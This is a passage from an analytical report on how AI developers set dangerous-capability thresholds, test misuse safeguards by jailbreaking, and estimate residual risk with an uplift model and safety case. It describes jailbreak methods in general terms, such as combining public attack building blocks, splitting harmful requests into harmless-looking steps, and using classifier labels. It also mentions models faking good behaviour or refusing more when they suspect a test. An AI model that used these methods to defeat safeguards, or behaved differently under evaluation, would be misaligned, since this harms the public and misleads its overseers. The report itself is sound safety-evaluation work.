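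On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI began releasing it two days later. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring among the new restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may flag customers' legitimate work as misuse and interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

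In the worked example, the August announcement would have raised an observer's probability that the model has dangerous capabilities from 0.30 to about 0.63. If the observer fully accepts the September finding, that probability rises to 1 and the break-even effectiveness rises to its upper limit of 0.70. GPT-6 Astra's safeguards would then have to prevent more than 70% of misuse for the observer to expect less harm from Astra than from an unprotected model of unknown capability. Astra succeeded in the AI Security Institute's tests with its safeguards off, which is a reason to take OpenAI's finding seriously.

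Astra also shows that developers can take precautions and still determine whether a model has a dangerous capability. Hacking ability may be easier to establish than biological capability, because testers can let a model attack realistic systems and see within hours whether it gets in, while nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

Anthropic has made its precaution in biology routine. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers models that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers models that can help stronger groups, such as teams of experts with moderate resources, make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for CB-1 models and to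 extend them to a wider range of requests for CB-2 models.

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities in July 2026, and reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in September. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports that it used the same protections as for Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". Treating a model as having a capability still does not mean that Anthropic found the model to have it. And because Anthropic now applies these protections to one model after another, an outsider can infer much less from them about any particular model than in May 2025.

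The decision about CB-2 is now the most informative one, because it has also become difficult. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card judged that the model, which the company also offers as Mythos 5, had not crossed CB-2. But Anthropic called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to the LessWrong post on warning levels, Anthropic added protections in response to both thresholds, although it had found only one of them crossed. An outsider should read the extra protections much like ASL-3 on Opus 4, as a sign that the developer has real doubts.

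*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the next version, found that most of Anthropic's case for ruling out CB-2 depends on exercises in which people question the model. The model failed to show sound strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. If a later model shows these abilities, Anthropic may again be unable to rule out CB-2, with few automated tests to help it decide whether the model is dangerous.

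## GPT-5.6 Sol and its rivals: measuring how hard safeguards are to defeat

The break-even calculation requires a figure for how much misuse the safeguards prevent. Nobody can measure that before release, because it depends on what real attackers will do. Testers can instead measure how much time or money they themselves need to get past the safeguards. In the summer of 2026, two groups did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable public model, and their results look contradictory. The research organisation FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks and found none that worked reliably. The AI Security Institute reportedly found reliable attacks in every round of its testing, often within hours.

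### Fifteen hundred attacks on each model

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test of four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half are technical requests with no innocent use, and the other half state a harmful aim plainly. A jailbreak counts as universal if it gets a usable answer to at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

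The attacks were combinations of 67 known building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They repeated this step with 24 requests, then ran the remaining attacks on the full 72.

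| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |

These counts include any attack that was universal in at least one domain. By this measure, the expert's attacks worked 77% of the time against Grok 4.5 and 46% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for the random ones. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which it had tested two weeks earlier.

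The gap between the two pairs of models is almost certainly real. All four faced the same attacks, and the differences in how they were tested, if anything, favoured the weaker pair, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers screened those two at a high reasoning setting but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium one, and models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. The researchers also allowed the stronger pair answers of up to 128,000 tokens, compared with 30,000 for Grok 4.5 and 8,192 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A shorter limit could only have hidden successful attacks, and even at the lowest limit, fewer than 0.1% of answers may have been cut off. The expert's attacks also did best against the same models and in the same domains as the random attacks, so the ranking does not depend on who chose the attacks.

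The automated grading is a bigger worry. The researchers checked their graders against human labels for 600 answers. The graders counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, and 33% in biology. If the misses were random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and would clear the 75% bar less than one time in ten. Grading errors may partly explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models.

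Missed successes are unlikely to be the whole reason. The misses probably fall mostly on borderline answers, so the graders would miss fewer successes from a strong jailbreak, and they recognised ten expert-designed biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Missed successes are also a poor explanation for the two models with no jailbreaks at all. People labelled 100 randomly chosen answers from each of their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review none counted as a real jailbreak.

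### What the dollar figures measure

To estimate a cost, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries attacks one at a time. The attacker tests each attack on eight requests, discards it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise tests it on about a hundred more to be confident that it is universal. The estimated cost is the price of one attempt, times the number of attempts per attack, times the number of attacks the attacker expects to try. They raise the estimate when the successful attacks are near-duplicates, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same idea than one of ten separate ideas.

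The answer depends heavily on such assumptions. For Grok 4.5 in cyber, this attacker would spend $206, but one who skipped the quick screen would spend $954. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for the same model and domain, which appears to be a simple average of money spent per jailbreak found. The figures are therefore poor estimates of what an attack would cost, but they are good for ranking safeguards, because the order of the models never changed when the researchers varied their assumptions.

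These costs also include only what the model's provider charges. They leave out the attacker's labour, the cost of building FAR.AI's tools and the risk of a banned account, all of which would make a real attack more expensive. But someone who copies a jailbreak from a public forum pays nothing to find it.

The researchers calculated the $14,200 figure differently because their search found nothing, which left them without an observed success rate. They took the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the failures and calculated what an attacker would spend at that rate. They got the same $14,200 for Claude Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for the biology safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure therefore reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any safeguard. Ten times as many failures would have raised it about tenfold.

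The $14,200 floor may also overstate what an economical attacker would have to spend. The quick screen cuts the estimated cost on the two weaker models to between a fifth and an eleventh of what it is otherwise, but the researchers report the same floor with or without the screen. Many attackers could afford even $14,200. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, for example, has up to $30,000 to spend.

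### What zero successes shows

Let *p* be the probability that an attack drawn at random from FAR.AI's pool is a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The chance that 1,000 such attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^1000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. (Statisticians use a short cut called the rule of three: after *n* failures and no successes, the upper bound is about 3/*n*.)

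| True success rate per attack | Chance of no success in 1,000 attacks | Chance of a success in the next 500 | Chance of a success in the next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (as on Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Less than 1 in 10 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 5% | 63% |

The test rules out GPT-5.6 Sol being as easy to break as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is much less useful for distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, a difference that would matter a lot to an attacker who can make 500 attempts. At the upper bound, another 500 random attacks would probably find a universal jailbreak. If 0.3% of the 100 million combinations work, the pool contains 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and a search of 1,000 could still have missed all of them.

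The expert's 500 failures are probably stronger evidence than the failures of the random attacks, even though there were fewer of them and they give an upper bound of only 0.6% on the expert's success rate. The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If they were at least 12 times as likely to work on GPT-5.6 Sol, the 0.6% bound implies a random success rate below 0.05%. But the expert's advantage could be smaller against better safeguards, since OpenAI may have already defended against the building blocks that work well on other models.

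Neither bound applies to an attacker who learns from failure. The researchers fixed every attack in advance, so a near success could not inform the next attempt. They left out automated methods that adapt to a model's responses because these cost too much to run at this scale, though they acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced one such method, which it said could generate universal jailbreaks against the strongest defences. A success rate per random attack is the wrong quantity to estimate for an attacker with a tool like that.

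### The institute's results on the same model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in the model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing up to that point. Some worked for long tasks in which the model acts on its own, such as finding flaws in software and building attacks that exploit them. They did not seem to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

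The institute does not seem to have published this finding itself. Its list of posts in late November 2026 includes several on GPT-5.6 Sol's contemporaries and successors but none on the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence is therefore OpenAI's account of the institute's work. That account is probably accurate, since a company has little reason to invent bad news about its own product. But OpenAI does not report how many rounds there were, how many hours each jailbreak took or what share of requests each one unlocked.

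| | FAR.AI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Week of 13 July 2026 | Several rounds, reported by 9 July |
| Version of GPT-5.6 Sol | The one customers used | Successive versions, which OpenAI improved between rounds |
| Attackers | 1,000 random attacks and 500 from one expert, all fixed in advance | A specialist team working over several rounds |
| Access | The same as any paying customer's | Also the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier labels |
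| Tasks | Written answers in five domains | Cyber, including long tasks with many steps |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | Some in every round |

The two results are compatible because the tests differed in so many ways. The institute's access was probably a large advantage, because testers can work out why an attempt failed if they see the classifier's labels, which real attackers cannot see. OpenAI had also tried to block the reported jailbreaks before FAR.AI started. But the institute's testers could revise their attacks as well, and no published test separates the effect of access from that of skill and persistence.

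The same pattern had appeared with GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. FAR.AI later found nothing on GPT-5.5 with its 1,500 attacks. Someone who knew only FAR.AI's results would probably have been too confident in both models' safeguards, at least against skilled attackers.

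OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, and tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With the blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's capability. With the blocking on, the model solved 10.0% under the jailbreak, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The 0% covers only one attack, which OpenAI had already studied, so it is a much narrower result than FAR.AI's. Even at an assumed $1 an hour, the search would have cost more than $700,000, yet the institute's specialists were still finding jailbreaks within hours. Automated search is evidently a poor substitute for people who know what to look for and can see why an attempt failed.

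A successful jailbreak can also provide evidence about capability if it leaves the model's skill intact, because the tester can then directly observe something close to a helpful-only version. The institute's jailbreaks seem to have been good enough for this. FAR.AI's may have been too, but its graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct. The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is therefore evidence about the model's safeguards, but it provides almost no evidence about how dangerous the model would be without them.

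### Strength against whom, in what and when

GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards appear to be stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, so the results don't support calling them strong or weak overall. OpenAI tested its monitoring system on deliberately difficult examples, and the system flagged 94.8% of the dangerous ones in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity. The examples differ between the domains, so the two rates aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is consistent with the institute's success in cyber. Nothing in the system card suggests that the institute's jailbreaks also worked for biology.

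A new version of a model can have stronger safeguards in one domain and weaker ones in another, as Grok 4.5 did. The expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for its predecessor, Grok 4.3, and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was as easy to break as Grok 4.3 or easier. A buyer who heard only that no known biology jailbreak still worked on Grok 4.5 could have concluded that its safeguards had improved overall.

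Results also go out of date quickly. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. But the time its experts needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, between two models released six months apart. The six hours for GPT-5.5 are not evidence that this progress has reversed, because the models, the requests and possibly the testers' access were different. Both findings are consistent with developers making jailbreaks slower to find without eliminating them.

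By December 2026 all four companies had newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the start-up Gray Swan tested some of these models and found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The account is brief, second-hand and without figures, but it points to the same gap in FAR.AI's method, which followed each attack with at most a scripted follow-up.

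So a useful statement about safeguards has to be narrow, such as "in July 2026, random combinations of public techniques rarely or never produced a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol". In the formula from the first section, *s* is the probability that the safeguards stop all relevant misuse. Given the institute's result, *s* should be close to zero for a skilled team with inside information attacking the version the institute tested, but it could still be high for a novice who pastes in attacks from a public forum. Using one value for both would overestimate the novice or underestimate the team.

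### Do testers have to be better than attackers?

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2024 that tests of this kind can rule out misuse only if the evaluators are better at defeating safeguards than the attackers. Attackers who are more skilled or have more time may find what the evaluators missed. This condition is hard to meet because an evaluator usually has a small team and a few weeks before release, while attackers can keep working for as long as the model is available and can share what they find.

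The argument applies fully to FAR.AI's zeros but hardly at all to the institute's findings. Testers' skill matters only when they fail, because a success proves that a jailbreak exists regardless of their skill. OpenAI gave testers more access than any attacker has, which is a sensible response because it lets a small team make up for some of the attackers' advantage in time and numbers.

The effort measured in a test still sets a lower bound for people less skilled than the testers. If a specialist team needs seven hours, someone with less skill and information will usually need longer. Much of the concern about biological weapons is about novices, so a test by specialists is informative about that risk even if a hostile government could defeat the safeguards faster. But seven hours is not a minimum for a more skilled attacker, who might need only one hour.

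This seems right for a single attacker, but it is weaker for a large group. Suppose each of 1,000 novices has a 0.5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 99.3%, and that person can publish it, so the others need only enough skill to copy it. The bound therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks a public jailbreak, which neither FAR.AI's test nor the institute's measured.

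### Effort is not yet risk

A figure of $58 or six hours measures how hard it is to take one step towards causing harm. To convert that effort into expected harm, a developer also needs to estimate how many people will attempt the step, how many will give up or switch to a weaker model, and what those who succeed can do with the answers.

Effort measured in hours is also hard to compare with effort measured in dollars. If one specialist paid $200 an hour had done the institute's six hours of work on GPT-5.5, the jailbreak would have cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the minimum FAR.AI gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two figures come from different methods used against different models, and an attacker may not be able to hire someone with the institute's expertise at any price.

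Outside testers and developers also disagree about how much a given jailbreak matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that companies assess reported jailbreaks privately and have an incentive to downplay them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, so he is not neutral either. Without a common scale, outsiders cannot tell whether the company or the tester is exaggerating.

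Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale when it made Claude Fable 5 available again after withdrawing it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers only cyber misuse. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. A rater gives a jailbreak between zero and three points on each of four questions:

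| Question | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| How much capability does it add? | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About as much as a model without safeguards |
| How widely does it work? | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| How easy is it to use? | Hardest | Easiest |
| How easy is it to find? | Hardest | Easiest |

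The answers produce scores for severity and likelihood, which are added to give a rating from low to critical. Added capability counts most and limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. FAR.AI's dollar figures mainly help to estimate how easy a jailbreak is to find. The institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score near the top for added capability, because the model kept its skill, but lower for ease of discovery, because the testers had help that attackers lack. Scoring these questions separately is clearly better than using a single dollar figure.

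One weakness of the scale as a measure of risk is that its baseline moves, as it does when developers compare a new open model only with existing ones. If other models become more capable and stay easy to jailbreak, the same jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol will get a lower score, even though an attacker could do just as much damage with it. A moving baseline is reasonable for deciding which vulnerability to fix first, but not for judging whether total risk is acceptable.

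The other weakness is that the framework adds severity to likelihood, whereas expected harm is their product. If each score ran from zero to six, a jailbreak with six points for severity and none for likelihood would have the same total as one with three points for each, although their expected harms could be very different. The limits set by added capability may correct some of this. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the ratings before then.

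## The uplift model: from effort needed to defeat safeguards to residual risk

In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues published a method they call an *uplift model*, which estimates yearly harm from the effort needed to defeat safeguards. It combines red-team results with estimates of how long attackers are willing to work and how much the AI model's answers would help them. The AI Security Institute, which helped develop the method, wanted a way to set thresholds for safeguard strength at a given level of risk, according to its summary *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

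The method assumes that capability tests have already shown that the model is dangerous without safeguards, so the developer has to show that the safeguards keep the risk below some limit.

### Measuring the delay

Threat experts start by writing a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of one route to harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The team that builds the safeguards never sees these requests, so it can't tune the safeguards to them. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute milder ones, provided it trained the model to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly.

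A red team then tries to get the answers. Its members can reword a request, split it up, or use a jailbreak found online or bought on a black market. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the helpful-only version's answer). The result is a curve for each tester that relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. Testers can take the requests in any order, which makes the test cautious, since a real attacker needs answers to particular questions, not just the easy ones. To keep contractors motivated, the developer pays them a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the others. It also makes sure that none of them owns shares in the company.

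If the developer banned testers' accounts as it bans users', testers would be locked out for much of the test and the results would be erratic. Instead, testers in the main test are only notified when they would have lost their account, and a penalty is added to their recorded time. To estimate the penalty, a second red team tries to get around the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods that the testers cannot try.

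Patching creates the opposite problem, because a tester with a working jailbreak could fulfil the whole set of requests before the developer's next daily update. In the example, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so during the test the developer also updates the models after every three fulfilled requests.

Finally, the developer pools the curves and extrapolates beyond the hours it tested. Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation difficult, which is partly why they prefer tests that continue for as long as the model is in use.

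### The equations

The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts |
| *D* | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts |
| *T*, with density f(t) | Time that a person puts into an attempt, and how likely each duration is | Experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time *t* if nobody deploys the model | Experts |
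| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the helpful-only version | Experts, using capability tests |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the safeguarded version | The calculation below |
| *Q* | Harmful requests that a novice makes per day with the helpful-only version | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests | Red-team tests |

An "attempt" means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by the route in question. The expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success over all the durations that attackers might choose:

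R = *a* × *D* × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Using p_none, p_pre or p_post for p(t) gives the expected harm without the model, with an unprotected model or with a safeguarded one. The uplift is the difference that the safeguarded model makes:

U = R_post − R_none

(The paper's formula for the harm without the model contains p_pre, evidently a misprint for p_none.)

The red-team results enter through one further equation:

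**p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)**

Safeguards increase the time a novice needs to make *r* requests from r/Q days to r/Q + E(r) days. The equation assumes that getting the same answers later does not change the novice's chance of success. Safeguards therefore stretch the curve of success over a longer time, and some novices will run out of time before making much progress.

### A worked example

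Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year, each lasting 60 days, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. An attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 1% chance with the helpful-only version. Both chances rise in proportion to the time spent. A novice with the helpful-only version makes two requests a day, so *Q* is 2. These numbers and those below are illustrative.

Now suppose the safeguards add half a day of work to each request, so that E(r) is r/2 days. In 60 days the novice can make only 60 requests, which would have taken 30 days without safeguards. The chance of success is therefore 0.5%, the same as after 30 days without safeguards, and the expected harm is 10 × $1 billion × 0.005, or $50 million a year.

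| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | $10 million | – |
| Unprotected model | 1% | $100 million | $90 million |
| Safeguards double the time needed | 0.5% | $50 million | $40 million |
| The same, with a 20% chance that a universal jailbreak is public | 0.6% | $60 million | $50 million |

In the last row, a public jailbreak would reduce E(r) to about zero for everyone and restore the full $100 million. The estimate is therefore 0.8 × $50 million + 0.2 × $100 million.

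The break-even effectiveness in the section on Claude Opus 4 was 53%. Safeguards that double the time needed cut the harm added by the model from $90 million to $40 million, a 56% reduction, which is slightly above break-even. With a 20% chance of a public jailbreak, they prevent only 44% of the added harm, so news that the developer adopted them should raise the observer's estimate of risk.

Expected harm also depends on whether attackers must defeat the safeguards for every request or only once. In the example, defeating them takes half a day per request, but a universal jailbreak takes time only until the novice finds it. Suppose a novice needs 70 hours to find one, ten times as long as the AI Security Institute's specialists needed for a model in 2025. That is about nine working days, and the other 51 days of the attempt are as productive as if the model had no safeguards. The expected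 harm is then $85 million. But if the developer blocks each jailbreak after about nine days of use, the novice spends roughly half of the attempt searching, and the expected harm falls to about $50 million. For long projects like these, how quickly the developer patches jailbreaks can matter more than how hard the first one was to find.

### What the estimate depends on

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative.

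The shape of p_pre probably matters most. If the model increases the chance of success only after 40 days of unimpeded work, safeguards that double the time needed keep a 60-day attempt from reaching that point, and the expected harm drops to the $10 million that would occur without the model. If all the benefit comes in the first 10 days, the same safeguards leave the expected harm at $100 million. The red-team results are identical in both cases, but the estimates differ by a factor of ten. Experts have to estimate this curve, and the laboratory trials described earlier are far too small to determine it.

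The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires. It treats the number of attempts, how long people spend on them and the damage from a success as the same with and without the assistant. The estimate would be too low if a capable assistant attracted people who would not otherwise try, or helped them do more damage when they succeed, and either might happen. The estimate could also be too high, because the model counts a ban only as lost time, although some people would stop for fear that the developer might report them to the police.

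Measuring uplift against a world without the assistant creates another problem. Timm and colleagues point out that attackers stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model that helps them. If an equally capable rival model had no working safeguards, the expected harm would be $100 million whatever this developer did, so the developer's model would provide no uplift and its safeguards would prevent no harm. As with gpt-oss, the remedy is to limit absolute risk as well as uplift.

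The equation for p_post also needs a correction when safeguards are very strong. If they make everything take 11 times as long, the equation gives a 0.09% chance of success, which is lower than the 0.1% chance without any model. An attacker can always work without the model, so a developer should use the larger of the two chances.

Assuming that attempts are independent does not change the expected number of successes, which is the sum of the individual chances either way. But the chance of a very bad year depends on whether attempts tend to succeed together, as they do when a public jailbreak helps every attacker at once.

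### Averaging over uncertain effectiveness

Some attackers will evade the safeguards faster than others, and the developer does not know exactly how strong the safeguards are. Using the average delay to account for both can give badly wrong results.

Suppose the extra time is equally likely to be zero or ten times the original. If it is zero, the expected harm is the full $100 million. If it is ten times the original, the safeguards reduce the expected harm to the $10 million that would occur without the model. The average is $55 million, or 55% of the unprotected level. The mean extra time is five times the original, which makes the total time six times as long. Calculating the expected harm from that mean would give one-sixth of the unprotected level, or 17%.

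The average delay is misleading because most of the benefit comes from the first part of the delay. A delay of five times the original duration removes 83% of the harm, but doubling that delay removes less than another 8 percentage points. A chance that the safeguards are extremely strong therefore cannot make up for an equal chance that they are useless. Safeguards *known* to add only 0.8 times the original duration would leave about the same risk as this gamble.

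Using the average delay can also overstate the risk. If the model's help is useful only after the equivalent of 40 days of unimpeded work, and safeguards are known to add 40% to the time the work takes, a 60-day attempt gets far enough to benefit and the expected harm is $100 million. If the safeguards are equally likely to add nothing or 80%, the average delay is the same, but the expected harm is $55 million. Whatever the shape of the curve, the developer should calculate the risk for each possible level of effectiveness and then average the results.

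The same applies when capability is uncertain. Suppose the model is as likely as not to have the dangerous capability in the example, and otherwise adds no harm. Across all models, the safeguards are equally likely to add ten times the original duration or nothing. Harm then exceeds $10 million a year only if the model has the capability and the safeguards add nothing, so the probability of that much harm depends on how often the two occur together.

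| Relation between capability and safeguards | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| The safeguards are useless for half of capable models and half of the others | $32.5 million |
| They are useless for 80% of capable models and 20% of the others | $46 million |
| They are useless for 20% of capable models and 80% of the others | $19 million |

Every row uses the same chance that the model is capable and the same chance that the safeguards work, but the highest estimate is more than twice the lowest. A developer that estimates the two chances separately and multiplies them is assuming they are independent, as in the first row, perhaps without realising it.

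A year without successful misuse would do little to reduce these uncertainties. Even if the model is certainly capable and its safeguards are useless, ten attempts with a 1% chance of success each will all fail about 90% of the time, compared with about 99% if the safeguards work. Such a year should therefore lower the probability that the safeguards are useless only from 0.50 to 0.48, and the expected harm from $55 million to $53 million. For rare and severe harm, red-team tests are much more informative about safeguards than a short record of use.

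### Layered safeguards

Suppose refusal training fails on 10% of dangerous requests and a classifier misses 10%. If these failures are independent, both layers fail on 1% of dangerous requests.

Failures of different safeguard layers are probably not independent. According to a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an attacker who splits a harmful request into innocent-looking steps can get past both refusal training and classifiers built from language models. Suppose two layers each fail on 10% of requests, and a tenth of each layer's failures come from a trick that defeats both. The trick makes both layers fail on 1% of requests. Each layer also fails on another 9% for unrelated reasons, and these failures coincide on 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.8%, of requests. Both layers therefore fail on about 1.8% of requests, compared with 1% if all their failures were independent.

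| Number of layers | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared by all layers | Half of failures shared by all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Adding more layers of the same kind cannot reduce the risk from failures those layers share. If a developer's first two layers both screen text, an identity check would probably help more than a third text screen, because splitting a request into parts doesn't hide who is asking.

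A developer can measure how much failures overlap by testing the second layer on the requests that got past the first. In the example where a tenth of failures are shared, the classifier misses 18% of those requests, compared with 10% of all dangerous requests. The Forum recommends testing safeguards separately and together. Separate tests make it easier to find the weak component, while joint tests can expose weaknesses in combinations of components that work well alone.

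Even a correct joint failure rate can make safeguards look better than they are, because attackers keep trying. If tries were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once at a failure rate of 1% per try, and an 84% chance at 1.8%. Bans help by limiting the number of tries, even though they do not block any particular answer. In the uplift model, this adds days to E(r).

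### When the safeguards fail suddenly

To keep the risk below the limit, the hypothetical developer follows three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit. While the model is in use, a red team keeps testing the safeguards and also watches social media and black markets. If the tests predict that risk will exceed the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

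To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment many times. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards. Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed the unprotected model would allow. With the paper's example settings, the risk passed the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. So a developer that responds within a month would stay under the limit if it noticed the jailbreak within the first two months.

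The safety margin exists because this kind of misuse is slow. In the worked example, the annual rate of harm would rise steadily from $50 million to $100 million over the 60 days after the jailbreak, as a growing share of each attempt took place without working safeguards. If the limit were $75 million, the developer would have 30 days to both notice the jailbreak and deal with it. If attempts took only two weeks and had the same chances of success, the developer would have seven days. Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month period as arbitrary and agree that it would be too long for harm that an attacker could cause within days. They leave such fast threats as an open problem.

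The simulation may be too optimistic even for slow threats. The uplift model assumes that novices make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more. But somebody who learns of a new jailbreak has good reason to ask every question at once, before the developer can block it, and save the answers. They would still have those answers if the developer restricted access a month later. A more cautious simulation would assume that every active attacker gets full help on the day the jailbreak appears, which would leave a much shorter margin or none.

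### The safety case

Clymer and colleagues assemble this evidence into a safety case. Its main claim is that the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above the limit, and it depends on three others:

- The assistant can raise the risk that far only by helping novices along the route that the developer studied.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk from that route stays below the limit.
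- The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the model is in use.

The second claim requires the most support. The developer has to show that the test requests are representative, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the red team is more skilled than the average novice. It also needs cautious estimates of the delay from bans, the current risk, and the risk over the next month if the safeguards suddenly fail. For several of these points, the only evidence is "expert assessment".

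The developer must also show that the model behaves the same way in the test as in public use. Clymer and colleagues consider three plausible reasons why it might not, and argue that none is a serious concern in their example: rare misbehaviour, deliberately corrupted training data, and a model that fakes good behaviour. But there may be a more ordinary reason. In the study described earlier, Qwen3-32B refused much more often when its reasoning described a request as a safety test. If a model refused more often during red-teaming for this reason, the developer would overestimate the time that real attackers need.

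The more claims a case depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is false. Suppose it depends on eight claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all eight are true is only 66%. If a single false claim made the safeguards useless, the expected harm in the worked example would be 0.66 × $50 million + 0.34 × $100 million, or about $67 million. This figure is pessimistic, since most errors wouldn't make the safeguards useless, but a developer that reports $50 million is treating its whole argument as certain.

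Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution whenever a safety case is sensitive to its details. Cautious assumptions can compensate for this uncertainty, but too many of them would produce false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. The approach is also hard to apply when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, or when there are too many routes to harm for any set of requests to represent.

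### A cyber model without safeguards

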